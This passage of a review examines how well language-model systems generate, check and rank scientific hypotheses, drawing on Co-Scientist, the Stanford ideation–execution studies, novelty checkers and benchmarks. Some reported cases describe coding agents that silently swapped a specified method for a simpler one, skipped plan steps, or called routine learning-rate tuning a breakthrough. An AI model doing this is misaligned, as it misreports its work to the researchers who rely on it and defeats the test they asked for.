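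The original prompt described the model as "skilled at synthesizing ideas", which might have encouraged bridges. Neutral wording reduced the number of bridges by 10 per cent for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, but raised it by 4 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In a smaller test on 1,000 of the papers, both models produced bridges more often when they worked from their own summaries of the full texts instead of abstracts.

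The most serious limit of the comparison is that the human ideas had all survived months of work and peer review, while the models' ideas were first attempts. Researchers may think of many bridges and abandon them before publication. The models also had to find a gap among only a handful of papers, which the program had selected with hindsight. A person who knew more of the field might see other gaps.

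The classification is less certain than the published agreement scores suggest. Two authors checked 150 items, and their agreement with GPT-5.4-mini on the two sets of categories was 0.84 and 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. But they saw the model's label before deciding whether it was acceptable, and they had already used the same 150 papers to refine the categories. Each idea also counted under only one main label, although many fit two. These problems could shift the percentages but are unlikely to explain a fourfold difference.

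A bridge can be a very good idea, as Swanson's was. But the finding is a reason to also ask a model for other kinds of ideas, such as an explanation for a failed experiment or a replacement for one unreliable step.

### Co-Scientist's team of agents

Co-Scientist criticises hypotheses as it generates them. A scientist writes a research goal, which can be one sentence or a long document with hundreds of papers attached. The system converts this goal into a plan containing the scientist's preferences, constraints and criteria for a good hypothesis. A Supervisor agent then divides the work among six other agents, which Gottweis and colleagues describe as follows.

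- Generation searches the web, reads papers and writes hypotheses. It also simulates debates between experts and looks for chains of assumptions that would lead to a discovery if they were true.
- Reflection reviews the hypotheses. A quick review without web search discards obvious failures, and the survivors get a full review with search. Other reviews check a hypothesis one assumption at a time, or go through the proposed experiment step by step to find where it might fail.
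- Ranking compares hypotheses in pairs and gives each an Elo rating, as in chess.
- Proximity groups similar hypotheses, which helps to remove duplicates.
- Evolution writes new hypotheses based on the best ones, by combining them, simplifying them or making them more practical. The originals stay in the competition, so a bad revision does not replace a good idea.
- Meta-review collects criticisms that keep recurring and adds them to the other agents' prompts for the next round.

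Practical constraints can enter at the start, during review and during revision, but much depends on what the scientist writes. By default, a hypothesis should fit the goal and be plausible, novel, testable and safe. Feasibility is not a separate criterion. A hypothesis should be testable "within the constraints specified by the scientist", so if the scientist specifies none, one that requires forty years of flights could pass. The Evolution agent may write a more practical version, but the debates between top-ranked hypotheses focus on novelty, correctness and testability, so being practical may not help that version unless the scientist has made feasibility a criterion.

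Meta-review can make a useful objection more common. In an example from Gottweis and colleagues, 90 per cent of reviews mention that a proposed drug for a disease of the nervous system may not pass from the blood into the brain. Meta-review then prompts the Reflection agent to check this every time. But the objection has to appear in some review first, so if no agent has information about the size of the laboratory's magnet, later reviews will omit it too.

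### What search access changed

An ablation removes one part of a system to find out what that part contributes. Gottweis and colleagues conclude from one ablation that giving the Reflection agent web search "effectively prevented the hallucination of seemingly novel but implausible hypotheses". Their results support the claim about novelty much better than the claim about plausibility.

In one test, the agent reviewed ideas that other scientists had already published, so it should have rated their novelty as low. Its average rating was 6.14 out of 10 without search and 2.38 with search. The difference shows that a model judges novelty poorly from memory alone.

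The published ideas were also known to be correct, so this part of the test contained no implausible hypotheses to catch. Search raised the published ideas' average correctness score from 7.4 to 8.46, but the agent may have found the papers that reported them. The score would also have risen if the agent had started rating every idea higher.

A better test of plausibility includes wrong answers as well as right ones, so the team used GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and measured how often the agent scored a correct answer above an incorrect one. It did so 64.3 per cent of the time without search and 65.1 per cent with it, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This test used exam questions rather than hypotheses. The model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, is also old now, and a current system might benefit more from search. The ablation shows that search stops the agent from mistaking old ideas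 for new ones, but provides little evidence that it removes implausible ideas.

The effects of other agents were mostly modest. Revision by the Evolution agent raised precision on GPQA from 70.9 to 75.4 per cent, and raised the quality of hypotheses, as scored by an automatic judge, from 4.7 to 5.6. With Meta-review, the Reflection agent became better at recognising correct solutions in a dataset the team had built (from 0.521 to 0.597, where guessing would score 0.5), but hardly improved on GPQA (from 0.629 to 0.634). These results measure correctness and general quality, so they do not show whether the extra agents make hypotheses easier to carry out.

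### Choices open to a user

The easiest option is to write constraints into the prompt. They work best as facts that a reviewer could check, such as the equipment, the largest sample it can hold, the budget, the deadline, and the solvents that the safety office permits. "Be realistic" adds little because it doesn't specify what is realistic. Gottweis and colleagues' ablations tested the agents rather than the user's constraints, so the size of the benefit is unknown. A model can also ignore a constraint, and its hypotheses may violate any that the user forgot to mention.

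A stricter method is to make the system choose from a closed list of candidates. For one study, Gottweis and colleagues restricted Co-Scientist to 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer, which gives 78,200 possible pairs, none requiring a new compound. The silk proposal would have been more useful if the system had chosen from pigments the laboratory already had. But a list excludes every good idea that is not on it, and someone has to keep it up to date. One of the five drugs that the cancer specialists selected for the first laboratory tests was cerivastatin, a cholesterol drug that its manufacturer withdrew in 2001 after patients died of muscle breakdown. Doctors cannot prescribe it, although it can still kill cells in a dish.

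Using several models adds less variety than one might hope. Chen and colleagues found that when two different models were given the same papers, their ideas resembled each other more than either resembled the human idea. Agreement between two models on a connection between papers is therefore weak evidence that the connection is good. Giving one model a different set of papers, or telling it not to combine approaches, may produce more variety than adding a second model.

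More computation is worthwhile only once the constraints are in place. Across 203 research goals, Co-Scientist's hypotheses kept gaining higher ratings the longer it ran, but those ratings came from its own tournament. In Chen and colleagues' study, letting models reason at length before answering made their ideas less varied, with the share of bridges rising from 50 to 71 per cent for Qwen3-8B and from 52 to 59 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Extra computation also cannot reveal facts about the laboratory that nobody has written down. In the leukaemia study, an expert spent less than an hour on the initial prompt and about three hours choosing among the results. Spending another hour adding what the laboratory can and cannot do to the prompt would cost far less than one failed experiment.

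## Checking whether a hypothesis is new

A search can show that a hypothesis is old but cannot prove that it is new, because a matching paper may use different words or be missing from the database. Most hypotheses are also only partly new. A good check therefore records which part is new and where the searcher looked.

### Searching part by part

Take the hypothesis that an epoxy washer full of parallel ceramic platelets absorbs twice as much impact energy as one with random platelets.

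1. Write the claim as one sentence and break it into parts, such as the material, the change, the predicted effect and the intended use.
2. List other names for each part. An older paper may call platelets "flakes", alignment "orientation" and impact energy "toughness". Language models are good at producing such lists.
3. Search for each part, then for pairs of parts, then for the whole combination.
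4. Follow citations from the closest papers in both directions. Several systems in the survey by Hasib and colleagues do this automatically. Another, Scideator, describes related papers as pairs of a purpose and a mechanism, and searches for each pair. For the washers, one pair would be "absorb impact" and "parallel platelets".
5. Read the methods and results of the nearest papers. Look at theses, patents and conference abstracts too.
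6. For each part, write down the nearest earlier work and what remains different. Add the date and the search terms so that a colleague can repeat the search.

The record for the washers might look like this:

| Part of the claim | Nearest earlier work | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Ceramic platelets in epoxy | Many papers | Nothing |
| A magnet lines them up while the resin sets | Several papers | Nothing |
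| Parallel platelets double the impact energy | A 1994 thesis on "oriented flakes", with the same drop test | Nothing |
| Washers under the bolts of a cabin floor | None found | The application |

With this record, the laboratory can skip the drop test and start by testing whether the washers survive being bolted down. A search for the phrase "parallel platelets" would have missed the thesis.

### Distance between embeddings

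Reading takes hours, so systems that generate thousands of ideas automate the check. One method uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings usually get similar lists. The program computes an embedding *h* for the hypothesis and *p*ᵢ for each paper in the corpus, then measures the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. A simple novelty score is the distance to the nearest paper:

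novelty = 1 − maxᵢ cos(*h*, *p*ᵢ).

This score depends on wording as well as content. Embeddings handle common synonyms, but if a model invents a name for an old method, its proposal can end up farther from the paper that introduced the method and look newer than it is. A new claim can also look old if it reuses the wording of earlier work. "Parallel platelets halve the impact energy" contradicts the 1994 thesis and would be a new claim, but it would probably score as old because it shares so many words with the thesis.

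The way models phrase titles may also raise the score by adding to the distance between a generated idea and the literature. *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) compared the titles of up to 100 model-generated proposals and 100 human-written papers on each of 12 topics in language processing. A simple classifier that used only the words in a title, ignoring their order, correctly identified it as generated or human-written 94.2 per cent of the time. The generated titles were also closer to one another than the human-written ones, so a batch of ideas can be far from the literature and still contain little variety.

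### Checkers that search and compare

A literature-grounded checker retrieves papers and has a language model compare them with the proposal. Si and colleagues built one that searches Semantic Scholar much as their idea generator does, for up to ten rounds or 100 papers. The model then compares the proposal with each of the ten most relevant papers, and the program discards the proposal if any is substantially similar. According to Gupta and Pruthi, this step removes only about 1 per cent of proposals.

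In a test of how much such a checker misses, GPT-4o disguised the content of 480 papers as new proposals. Two models then tried to recognise the copies under three conditions.

| What the model had | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and its source paper | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The proposal and Semantic Scholar | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The proposal alone | 1.3% | 32.7% |

GPT-4o probably scored higher from memory because it wrote the copies. The first two rows show that failed searches cause most of the misses. If each model compares papers equally well in both conditions, Claude's searches found the source for about 58 per cent of the copies (0.513 / 0.888) and GPT-4o's for about 77 per cent. Both models also missed about one copy in nine through failed comparisons, even when given the original.

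Gupta and Pruthi tried two other tools, OpenScholar and Turnitin, on 36 of the copies, and neither detected any of them. OpenScholar searches 45 million open-access papers, partly by comparing embeddings of passages. Turnitin is a commercial plagiarism detector that matches text.

The test was easy in that each proposal copied a single paper known to be in Semantic Scholar, but limiting the checker to five rounds of searches and 50 papers made it harder. Both models date from 2024, and a current agent that searches for longer should find more. Because the test contained no original proposals, a checker that called everything a copy would have scored 100 per cent. The test therefore couldn't measure the rate of false alarms, which anyone choosing a checker also needs to know.

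### Experts who expected plagiarism

For their main study, Gupta and Pruthi recruited 13 researchers in language processing and gave them 50 model-generated documents. Of these, 36 were new proposals written with a slightly cheaper version of Si and colleagues' program, on topics the researchers knew well. Four were examples that Si and colleagues had published, and ten were sample papers from The AI Scientist, a system that writes whole machine-learning papers.

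The experts had to assume that each document was plagiarised and look for the source. They rated the overlap from 1 (completely original) to 5 (every step of the method matches a step in one or two earlier papers). A rating of 4 meant that a significant part of the method came from two or three papers. Gupta and Pruthi then checked each rating of 4 or 5 by emailing the earlier papers' authors.

After these checks, 12 of the 50 documents (24 per cent) had a confirmed rating of 4 or 5. Including six more whose source authors did not respond raises the share to 36 per cent. The experts rated only two documents completely original. Five of the 12 confirmed cases were among the 14 published examples, which developers had presumably chosen to show their systems at their best.

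One of those examples was a proposal to measure a language model's uncertainty with a "resonance graph". An earlier paper by Lin and colleagues had used the same method but called the graph a "weighted adjacency matrix", the standard term for a table of connection strengths. Lin and colleagues confirmed the match. The reviewers in Si and colleagues' own study had not noticed it, probably because they were judging novelty and feasibility instead of searching for a source. Similarly, Gottweis and colleagues asked the experts who assessed Co-Scientist to rate novelty "to the best of the expert's knowledge", so the average rating of 3.64 out of 5 depends partly on what those experts had read.

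The study included no human-written documents, so the 24 per cent figure does not show that models copy more than people do. Experts who expect plagiarism may also overestimate it, and in four cases the source authors lowered the rating by at least two points. But the experts had limited time and may have missed other sources. Overlap also does not show whether a model remembered the earlier method or arrived at it independently. This affects whether "plagiarism" is the right word, but a laboratory that tests the idea repeats earlier work in either case.

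### New to whom?

A hypothesis is new to the model if neither its training data nor the documents it retrieves contain the answer. It is new to the literature if nobody has published it, and new to the field if nobody working there knows it. For example, if four laboratories have seen the same kind of washer crack and told no one, the result is new to the literature but not to the field. Three prominent cases depend on these differences.

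### Co-Scientist and the stolen tails

Phages are viruses that infect bacteria. Many have a head that holds their DNA and a tail that attaches to the bacterium. Capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands (cf-PICIs) are pieces of DNA that make their own heads but no tails. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London wanted to know how these islands had spread to so many species of bacteria. According to Imperial College London's *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections*, they found that cf-PICIs take tails from unrelated phages. The tail determines which bacteria a phage can enter, so different tails give the islands access to different species.

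Before publishing this result, the group gave the question to Co-Scientist. Penadés says in Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* that they deliberately chose a question they had already explored. After two days, the system's top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs interact with the tails of diverse phages to expand their host range. Penadés emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his data. Google said it did not, according to the technology news site BGR.

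Critics pointed out that the system had received much of the answer. The material supplied to Co-Scientist included the group's 2023 paper, which reported that cf-PICIs steal phage tails to spread. At the time, the researchers believed that an island could only use tails from a phage infecting the same cell, but they later discovered that it could also pick up tails outside the cell. Penadés accepted that "everything was already published, but in different bits", and replied that the system had put the bits together. He also valued its four other hypotheses, and BGR reports that scientists are now studying one new idea from the system.

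A part-by-part record would list the theft of tails as old and the use of many kinds of tail to reach new species as new. If Google's answer to Penadés is correct, the full hypothesis was new to the model. It was also new to the literature, but not to the field, since Penadés's group already knew it. The prompt also drew attention to tails, because it asked how cf-PICIs reach new species and came with a paper about stolen tails. The case is good evidence that Co-Scientist can complete an argument from published pieces, as Swanson did with fish oil, but weaker evidence that it would have found the question.

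The system may have succeeded because it overlooked the supposed limit to tails from the same cell, a detail in the literature that was wrong.

### KIRA6 and a moderate rating

In another test, Gottweis and colleagues asked Co-Scientist for drugs that nobody had repurposed for acute myeloid leukaemia and that had no preclinical evidence against it. One proposal was KIRA6, which blocks the protein IRE1α. According to the system's own review, researchers had already explored IRE1α as a target in this leukaemia, but not with KIRA6. The system rated the proposal moderately novel.

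The system's rating seems right. Earlier work had already linked the target to the disease, though not the drug to the disease, and the system found that work. Gottweis and colleagues conclude that the system is "reasonably well calibrated" about novelty, but one case is not enough to show this, because calibration is how well ratings match the facts over many cases. Their figure caption calls KIRA6 "completely novel", which is less accurate than the system's rating. KIRA6 inhibited some leukaemia cells in the laboratory, but that result doesn't show whether the hypothesis was new.

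The rating also cannot cover unpublished work. A company could have tried KIRA6 on leukaemia cells years ago and never published the results, so the idea may not be new to the field.

Whether a hypothesis is new can depend on how it is worded. An earlier list from Co-Scientist included binimetinib for leukaemia patients who had not yet had any treatment. Doctors had already tested the drug in a phase II trial on patients whose leukaemia had returned or resisted treatment, so only the choice of patients was new.

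### Claude and the CRISPR-like repeats

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reports that the company's model made a discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching DNA databases for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. One agent noticed a row of evenly spaced repeats beside the gene for one of these enzymes in a phage. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing tool, but nobody yet knows what the new system does.

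Earlier studies had identified the enzyme. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), Anthropic claims novelty for the repeats and a partner gene next to them. In *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统*, a report for China's *Science and Technology Daily*, 张 (2026) writes that the agent compared its find with known families and searched the literature before passing it to people as a new system.

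No such search could have found the work of Mario Rodríguez Mestre. While completing a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, he kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems in a private Claude account. He told CNN that Anthropic's result "is essentially the same finding". Recul reports that he does not accuse the company of deliberately taking his work. He thinks it more plausible that Anthropic's search relied on more prior knowledge and human guidance than the company suggested.

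Anthropic did not respond to CNN's request for comment in October 2026, but in September it had told *The New York Times*, for the article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team cannot access them. If both statements are true, they rule out the two most obvious routes from Mestre's account to the discovery, but they do not address his point about human guidance. On that point, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, reports that the session transcripts show Claude examining the DNA directly and recognising the repeats as atypical. This supports the claim that an agent spotted the pattern, but the experts still chose the type of enzyme to search for. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin told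 CNN that such systems are good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts", and noted that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists.

The repeats and the partner gene appear to be absent from the earlier literature, but if Mestre is right, researchers in the field already knew about them. Judging whether they were new to the model requires relying on Anthropic's account of its training data, which outsiders cannot check. Outsiders also cannot compare the model's finding with Mestre's while Mestre's work remains unpublished.

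A laboratory about to spend months on a generated hypothesis can reduce the risk of repeating earlier work by asking two or three groups in the field whether they have tried it. Asking gives the idea away, so it makes most sense when repeating the experiment would be a much greater loss than sharing the idea.

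## Why novel proposals fail when people try to carry them out

Even when a search finds no earlier version of a hypothesis, the hypothesis can fail because nobody can run the test or because the idea works less well in practice than it sounded. Two linked studies at Stanford University offer the best evidence on the second kind of failure. Experts judged research ideas on paper in one study, and in the other, 43 researchers each spent about 100 hours carrying out one of those ideas.

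### Ideas judged on paper

Si and colleagues recruited 104 researchers in language processing, of whom 49 wrote ideas and 79 reviewed them (24 did both). Every idea had to concern prompting, which changes a language model's instructions rather than its weights. The team chose prompting because such projects need little hardware. The writers chose among seven topics, such as social bias or mathematics, and had ten days. For each human idea, the team took one that Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated on the same topic. A third group contained 49 model ideas that a member of the team picked by hand.

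People and the model filled in the same template, which asked for a step-by-step experiment plan and a fallback plan. A language model then rewrote everything in one style so reviewers could not recognise the source by tone. Reviewers scored each idea from 1 to 10.

| Average score | Human ideas | Model ideas | Model ideas picked by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
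| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The difference in novelty was statistically significant whether the team analyzed the scores by review, by idea or by reviewer, but the difference in feasibility could easily be due to chance. Feasibility also barely correlated with the overall score (0.10, compared with 0.73 for novelty and 0.85 for excitement), so reviewers could doubt that a project was practical and still recommend it.

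The experts did not submit their best ideas. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with their idea for the study, and on average they ranked it in the top 43 per cent of their own past ideas. Reviewers also disagreed a lot. When the team split them into two halves and compared which ideas each half put in the top and bottom quarters, the halves agreed 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The average scores are therefore more informative than the score of any single idea.

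### The same ideas after 100 hours of work

In the second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) assigned each of the 43 researchers a random idea from their preferred topics, without saying whether a person or the model had written it. There were 19 human ideas and 24 model ideas. The researchers had three months to write the code, run the experiments and describe them in a four-page paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the projects, also without knowing the source of the ideas.

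| Average score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Effectiveness scores fell after execution by 1.88 points for the model's ideas and 0.05 for the human ones. The earlier scores were predictions and the later ones reflected results, so the drop shows how far the first reviewers had overestimated the model's ideas. The researchers spent fewer hours on the model's ideas (94 on average, compared with 113), but reviewers gave the two groups nearly equal marks for code quality and for how closely the project followed the idea, so careless work is unlikely to explain the drop.

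The drop in novelty scores is odd, because running an experiment doesn't change how new an idea is. The second group of reviewers may have recognised familiar methods more easily in a finished paper than in a proposal. This would fit Gupta and Pruthi's finding that the "resonance graph" in one of this generator's proposals was an existing method under a new name.

### Why the drops differ significantly and the final scores do not

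After execution, the human ideas led by 0.66 points on effectiveness. With only 43 projects of very uneven quality, a lead of that size often arises by chance (p = 0.27). The difference between the two drops is larger because it also includes the lead that the model ideas had at the start:

(6.003 − 4.833) + (4.782 − 4.125) = 1.170 + 0.657 = 1.827.

Chance would rarely produce a swing of 1.83 points in a study of this size (p = 0.003). The data therefore show that the model ideas lost more points than the human ideas, but not that they ended up with lower scores.

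Si and colleagues give a different explanation. They say that comparing each idea's scores before and after execution removes the differences in quality between ideas. But this only helps if ideas that score well before execution also tend to score well afterwards. When the two sets of scores are equally spread out, subtracting one from the other reduces the noise only if their correlation is above 0.5, and the team found mostly weak correlations. The size of the change in scores probably matters more than the pairing.

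In another test, which treated all 181 reviews as independent, the human ideas' final lead was significant for effectiveness, excitement and the overall score. But the four or five reviews of each project describe the same strengths and weaknesses, so this test overstates the evidence.

Chance may also have enlarged the swing. In the first study, expected effectiveness averaged by idea was 5.10 for all human ideas and about 5.5 for all model ideas, but 4.83 and 6.00 for the ideas that people went on to execute. If the executed model ideas merely drew generous reviewers and the executed human ideas strict ones, the averages for all ideas are the better starting point. From there, the model ideas lose about 1.4 points and the human ideas 0.3, so the swing shrinks to about 1.1, which would probably be of borderline statistical significance with 43 projects.

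### What reviewers noticed only after execution

Reviewers of the written ideas often assumed the experiments would succeed. One wrote that a proposal for reducing bias would make a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". Once the ideas had been carried out, almost every reviewer discussed the measured performance. For example, a model-generated idea called Empathetic Cascading Networks did little better than simply prompting the model to be empathetic.

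They also found faults that were already visible in the plans. One project compared its method only with the simplest alternatives, another did not use the same metrics as earlier work, and a third needed too much computation. A reviewer can look for such faults before work starts by asking what the method will be compared with and how many times it calls the model.

The researchers who carried out the ideas made about three changes per idea in both groups. Six of the 24 model ideas called for people, such as native speakers or cultural experts, to rate the outputs, and the researchers replaced these raters with automatic scoring to save time and money. They made no such change to any human idea. When Si and colleagues excluded those six projects, the model ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores.

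These results provide little evidence about ideas that nobody can test. The instructions for the first study specified projects that fit into three months, and the team stopped only one project because of its idea, which was so vague that the researcher had to invent the method. The other model ideas were feasible but often disappointing. A generator without such limits, or one used in a field with expensive equipment, will probably produce more proposals that nobody can carry out.

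### Evidence from newer models

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was released in June 2024. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) warn in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that a limitation measured on one model is evidence about that model on that date, and that since 2019 newer models have overcome such limitations within months. The 1.88-point drop is therefore a poor estimate for current systems, but newer studies cover parts of the question.

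Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, asked Claude 4.5 Sonnet and other models for ways to improve the training of small language models, and had models write the code too. When Sonnet implemented 50 of its own ideas for each of two tasks, 84 per cent of the experiments on one task and 90 per cent on the other produced a valid result. When GPT-5 implemented the same ideas, the shares were 42 and 78 per cent. On the first task, at least 21 of GPT-5's 29 failures were therefore due to its implementation rather than the idea, unless Sonnet had simplified its ideas to make them run. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) also reports that many promising model ideas fail because the agent implementing them is not capable enough. A valid result shows only that a model could run the experiment, and neither work compared the ideas with a matched set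 of human ones.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people, but only by having reviewers judge written work, not by carrying out the proposals. Eleven reviewers judged 96 proposals from six models and 96 papers published in 2026. On a scale from 0 to 100, the proposals trailed the papers by 4 points for presentation, 12 for feasibility and 20 for expected success. The gap in expected success was wider for unusual proposals. It was 26 points for proposals that did not overlap with a 2026 paper, compared with 15 for those that did.

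The papers had an advantage because their ideas had already held up in experiments. Reviewers also guessed that 86 per cent of the proposals were AI-generated, compared with 39 per cent of the papers, and this suspicion may have lowered the proposals' scores. Most of the six models were small, so stronger ones might do better. Expected success is also the same kind of forecast that had misled reviewers at Stanford. Polished text can also mislead. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) found that in 10 of 26 pairs, a judge shown only the text preferred an untested rewrite to the idea that researchers had carried out.

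### High novelty and low feasibility in SGI-Bench

SGI-Bench, a set of more than 1,000 tasks from ten disciplines, seems to show a much larger gap between novelty and feasibility. *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025) describes how a team at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory built it and tested 24 models on it. In one task, the model reads about earlier work and its limitations, then proposes an idea with ordered steps, data, measures of success and an expected outcome.

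| Model | Novelty | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.08 | 18.87 |
| o3 | 73.74 | 22.90 |
| GPT-5.2-Pro | 71.19 | 19.53 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.36 | 20.58 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 33.25 | 14.06 |

No model scored higher for feasibility than o3. The gap between the columns depends heavily on how the team defined the scores. For feasibility, an expert drew a chart of the steps that a solution should contain, and a program measured how closely the model's steps matched it. Language models also voted on whether the model's idea or an expert's was more feasible. The score is the average of the two:

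feasibility = (similarity to the expert's steps + share of votes won) / 2.

This formula penalises good ideas that differ from the expert's. Suppose the expert's chart includes using a magnet to align ceramic platelets in epoxy. A proposal to align them by squeezing the resin through a narrow slot would lose similarity points, even if it were easier to carry out. The novelty score rewards distance from earlier work. The two columns also have different scales. An exact copy of the expert's idea would match every step and win about half of the votes, so it would score about 75 for feasibility rather than 100.

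Scores near 20 are still low, and using a stronger model barely improves them. GPT-5 scored far higher than the small model Qwen3-8B for novelty but slightly lower for feasibility. Either stronger models are little better at practical planning, or the score measures agreement with one expert more than practicality. The list of common faults is more useful than the scores. Proposals mentioned data without saying how to obtain or prepare them, named a type of algorithm without choosing a specific algorithm, left out settings and computing needs, and did not explain how the results of one step would be used in the next. The team concluded that many proposals fail because of such omissions rather than an unsound concept.

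### Four attempts at autonomous research

In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) tried to take four machine-learning ideas from a generated proposal to a finished paper with little human help. Agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed and planned the work, and the programming agent Claude Code carried it out. Three of the four attempts failed, even though Trehan and Chopra had asked the researchers who wrote the papers behind the ideas about quality and feasibility before choosing them.

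One failed proposal combined a learned simulation of an environment with a planner that searches through possible future actions. It specified a search depth of 50,000 and a limit of six hours on one graphics processor. An expert had raised concerns about the amount of computation, but the agents never addressed them. When training was only 1 per cent complete, Claude Code replaced the planner with a simpler standard method that it described as more efficient, but the new program could no longer test the original idea.

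Si and colleagues had run into the same problem in 2024, when an agent they built to carry out ideas often skipped or changed steps. Working code is therefore weak evidence that an idea was feasible unless someone has checked that the code follows the proposal.

The successful project tested whether inconsistent answers reveal a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety rules. They did not, because well-trained models refuse such prompts in consistent wording. A conference for AI-written research accepted the agents' paper, which explained this failure. The hypothesis was false but easy to test, because the project required only a collection of answers to analyse and no model training. Four projects are too few to show how often each problem occurs.

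Newer agents run experiments more reliably but often revert to familiar methods. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes agents that found a helpful change in the first hour and then spent the rest of the run adjusting settings around it. Claude Code repeatedly presented a standard way of lowering the learning rate as a creative breakthrough. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a manual review of the 252 best solutions from a range of models and tasks found only three that were novel. These tasks reward a high score, so reusing proven techniques is sensible. But the result suggests that the novelty of a model's proposal is a poor predictor of how much will remain once the model has to make the idea work.

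### Five kinds of impractical proposal

None of these studies counted how often proposals are impractical for each reason, but reviewers' comments and failed projects provide examples. Each kind of impractical proposal is missing something different and can be identified by asking a different question.

| Kind | Question that exposes it |
|---|---|
| Missing parameters | Would two laboratories that followed the plan do the same experiment? |
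| Unobtainable materials | Who supplies each item? |
| No adequate measurement | What would the measurement show if the hypothesis were false? |
| Excessive cost | How much time and money does the largest step need? |
| False assumption | What must already be true for the test to work? |

A plan has missing parameters when it leaves open a choice that affects the result. One model proposal in the first Stanford study included a step called "Constellation Formation", and a reviewer asked, "how do we do the weighted sum?" Different weights would give different methods, so a failure with one set would not refute the idea. The model can be asked for the weights, but it may invent them. If the numbers vary widely when the question is repeated in several new sessions, probably none of them is based on evidence.

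A proposal may depend on data or chemicals that are unavailable. Another reviewer in that study warned that data collection would delay a project if no existing dataset met its requirements. Laboratory proposals can also fail when they need a compound that nobody sells or can make. Availability depends on the purpose too. Laboratories can test the withdrawn drug cerivastatin on cells, but doctors cannot prescribe it. It helps to ask the model for a catalogue number or download link for every item and then check each one, because models can invent those too.

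A measurement is inadequate if it would look the same whether the hypothesis were true or false. One model proposed a way to make language models consider multiple perspectives, and planned to test it on questions that seemed to a reviewer to have a single correct interpretation. The method might not have raised the score even if it had worked perfectly. A poor comparison can also make a result uninformative. In one project that Trehan and Chopra describe, the baseline, the standard method to be improved on, performed 95 per cent below published results. The agents went on to test their hypothesis anyway, although any improvement over that baseline would have been meaningless.

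A proposal can require too much computing hardware even when the prompt asks for something feasible. Si and colleagues told their generator to consider feasibility, but one proposal included fine-tuning BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters. Ordinary fine-tuning needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so BLOOM would need 2.8 terabytes, or 36 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes each. A smaller model would solve the problem if the hypothesis did not depend on model size.

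Saving money on evaluation can also make the results unreliable. The Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting proposal called for native speakers and cultural experts to judge a model's answers, and this human evaluation was a major reason for its high excitement scores. The researcher who carried it out used a language model as the judge instead. A reviewer objected that nobody could tell whether the answers had become more suitable for each culture.

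If an experiment relies on a false assumption, its result doesn't show whether the hypothesis is true. One of the plans in Trehan and Chopra's project used Dreamer, a program that learns by acting in a simulated world, but called for training it on a fixed set of recorded images. Dreamer needs new experience as it learns, so the experiment could not work as planned, even if the idea behind it was good. Another proposal, from the Stanford generator, relied on the assumption that a language model can usually identify which of its own statements are false. A researcher could check that in an afternoon with 100 statements whose truth is known, before spending 100 hours on a method that depends on it.

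## Scoring and ranking hypotheses with language models

A system that generates a thousand hypotheses in a night needs to rank them, because nobody will read them all, let alone test them. Many systems leave the ranking to an LLM judge, often the same model that wrote the hypotheses. Current judges are far from matching expert opinion, and even one that matched it perfectly would make mistakes, because the experts in the Stanford studies overestimated how well model-generated ideas would work before anyone had carried them out.

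### Direct scores and pairwise comparisons

In direct scoring, the judge reads one hypothesis and a rating guide, then returns a number, such as 7 out of 10 for novelty. This takes one model call per hypothesis, but judges tend to give most hypotheses nearly the same number. If 70 of 100 hypotheses get a 7, a laboratory can't use the scores to choose among those 70.

In pairwise comparison, the judge chooses the better of two hypotheses. Comparing every pair among 100 hypotheses takes 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 calls. Rajwal, Das and Ghosal (2026) list several known biases in *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* Judges can favour a hypothesis for its position in the prompt, its length or its resemblance to conventional ideas. Asking twice with the order reversed exposes position bias, and a program can count a changed answer as a tie. The preference for conventional ideas is harder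 to detect because the conventional idea is often the better one.

### Elo ratings

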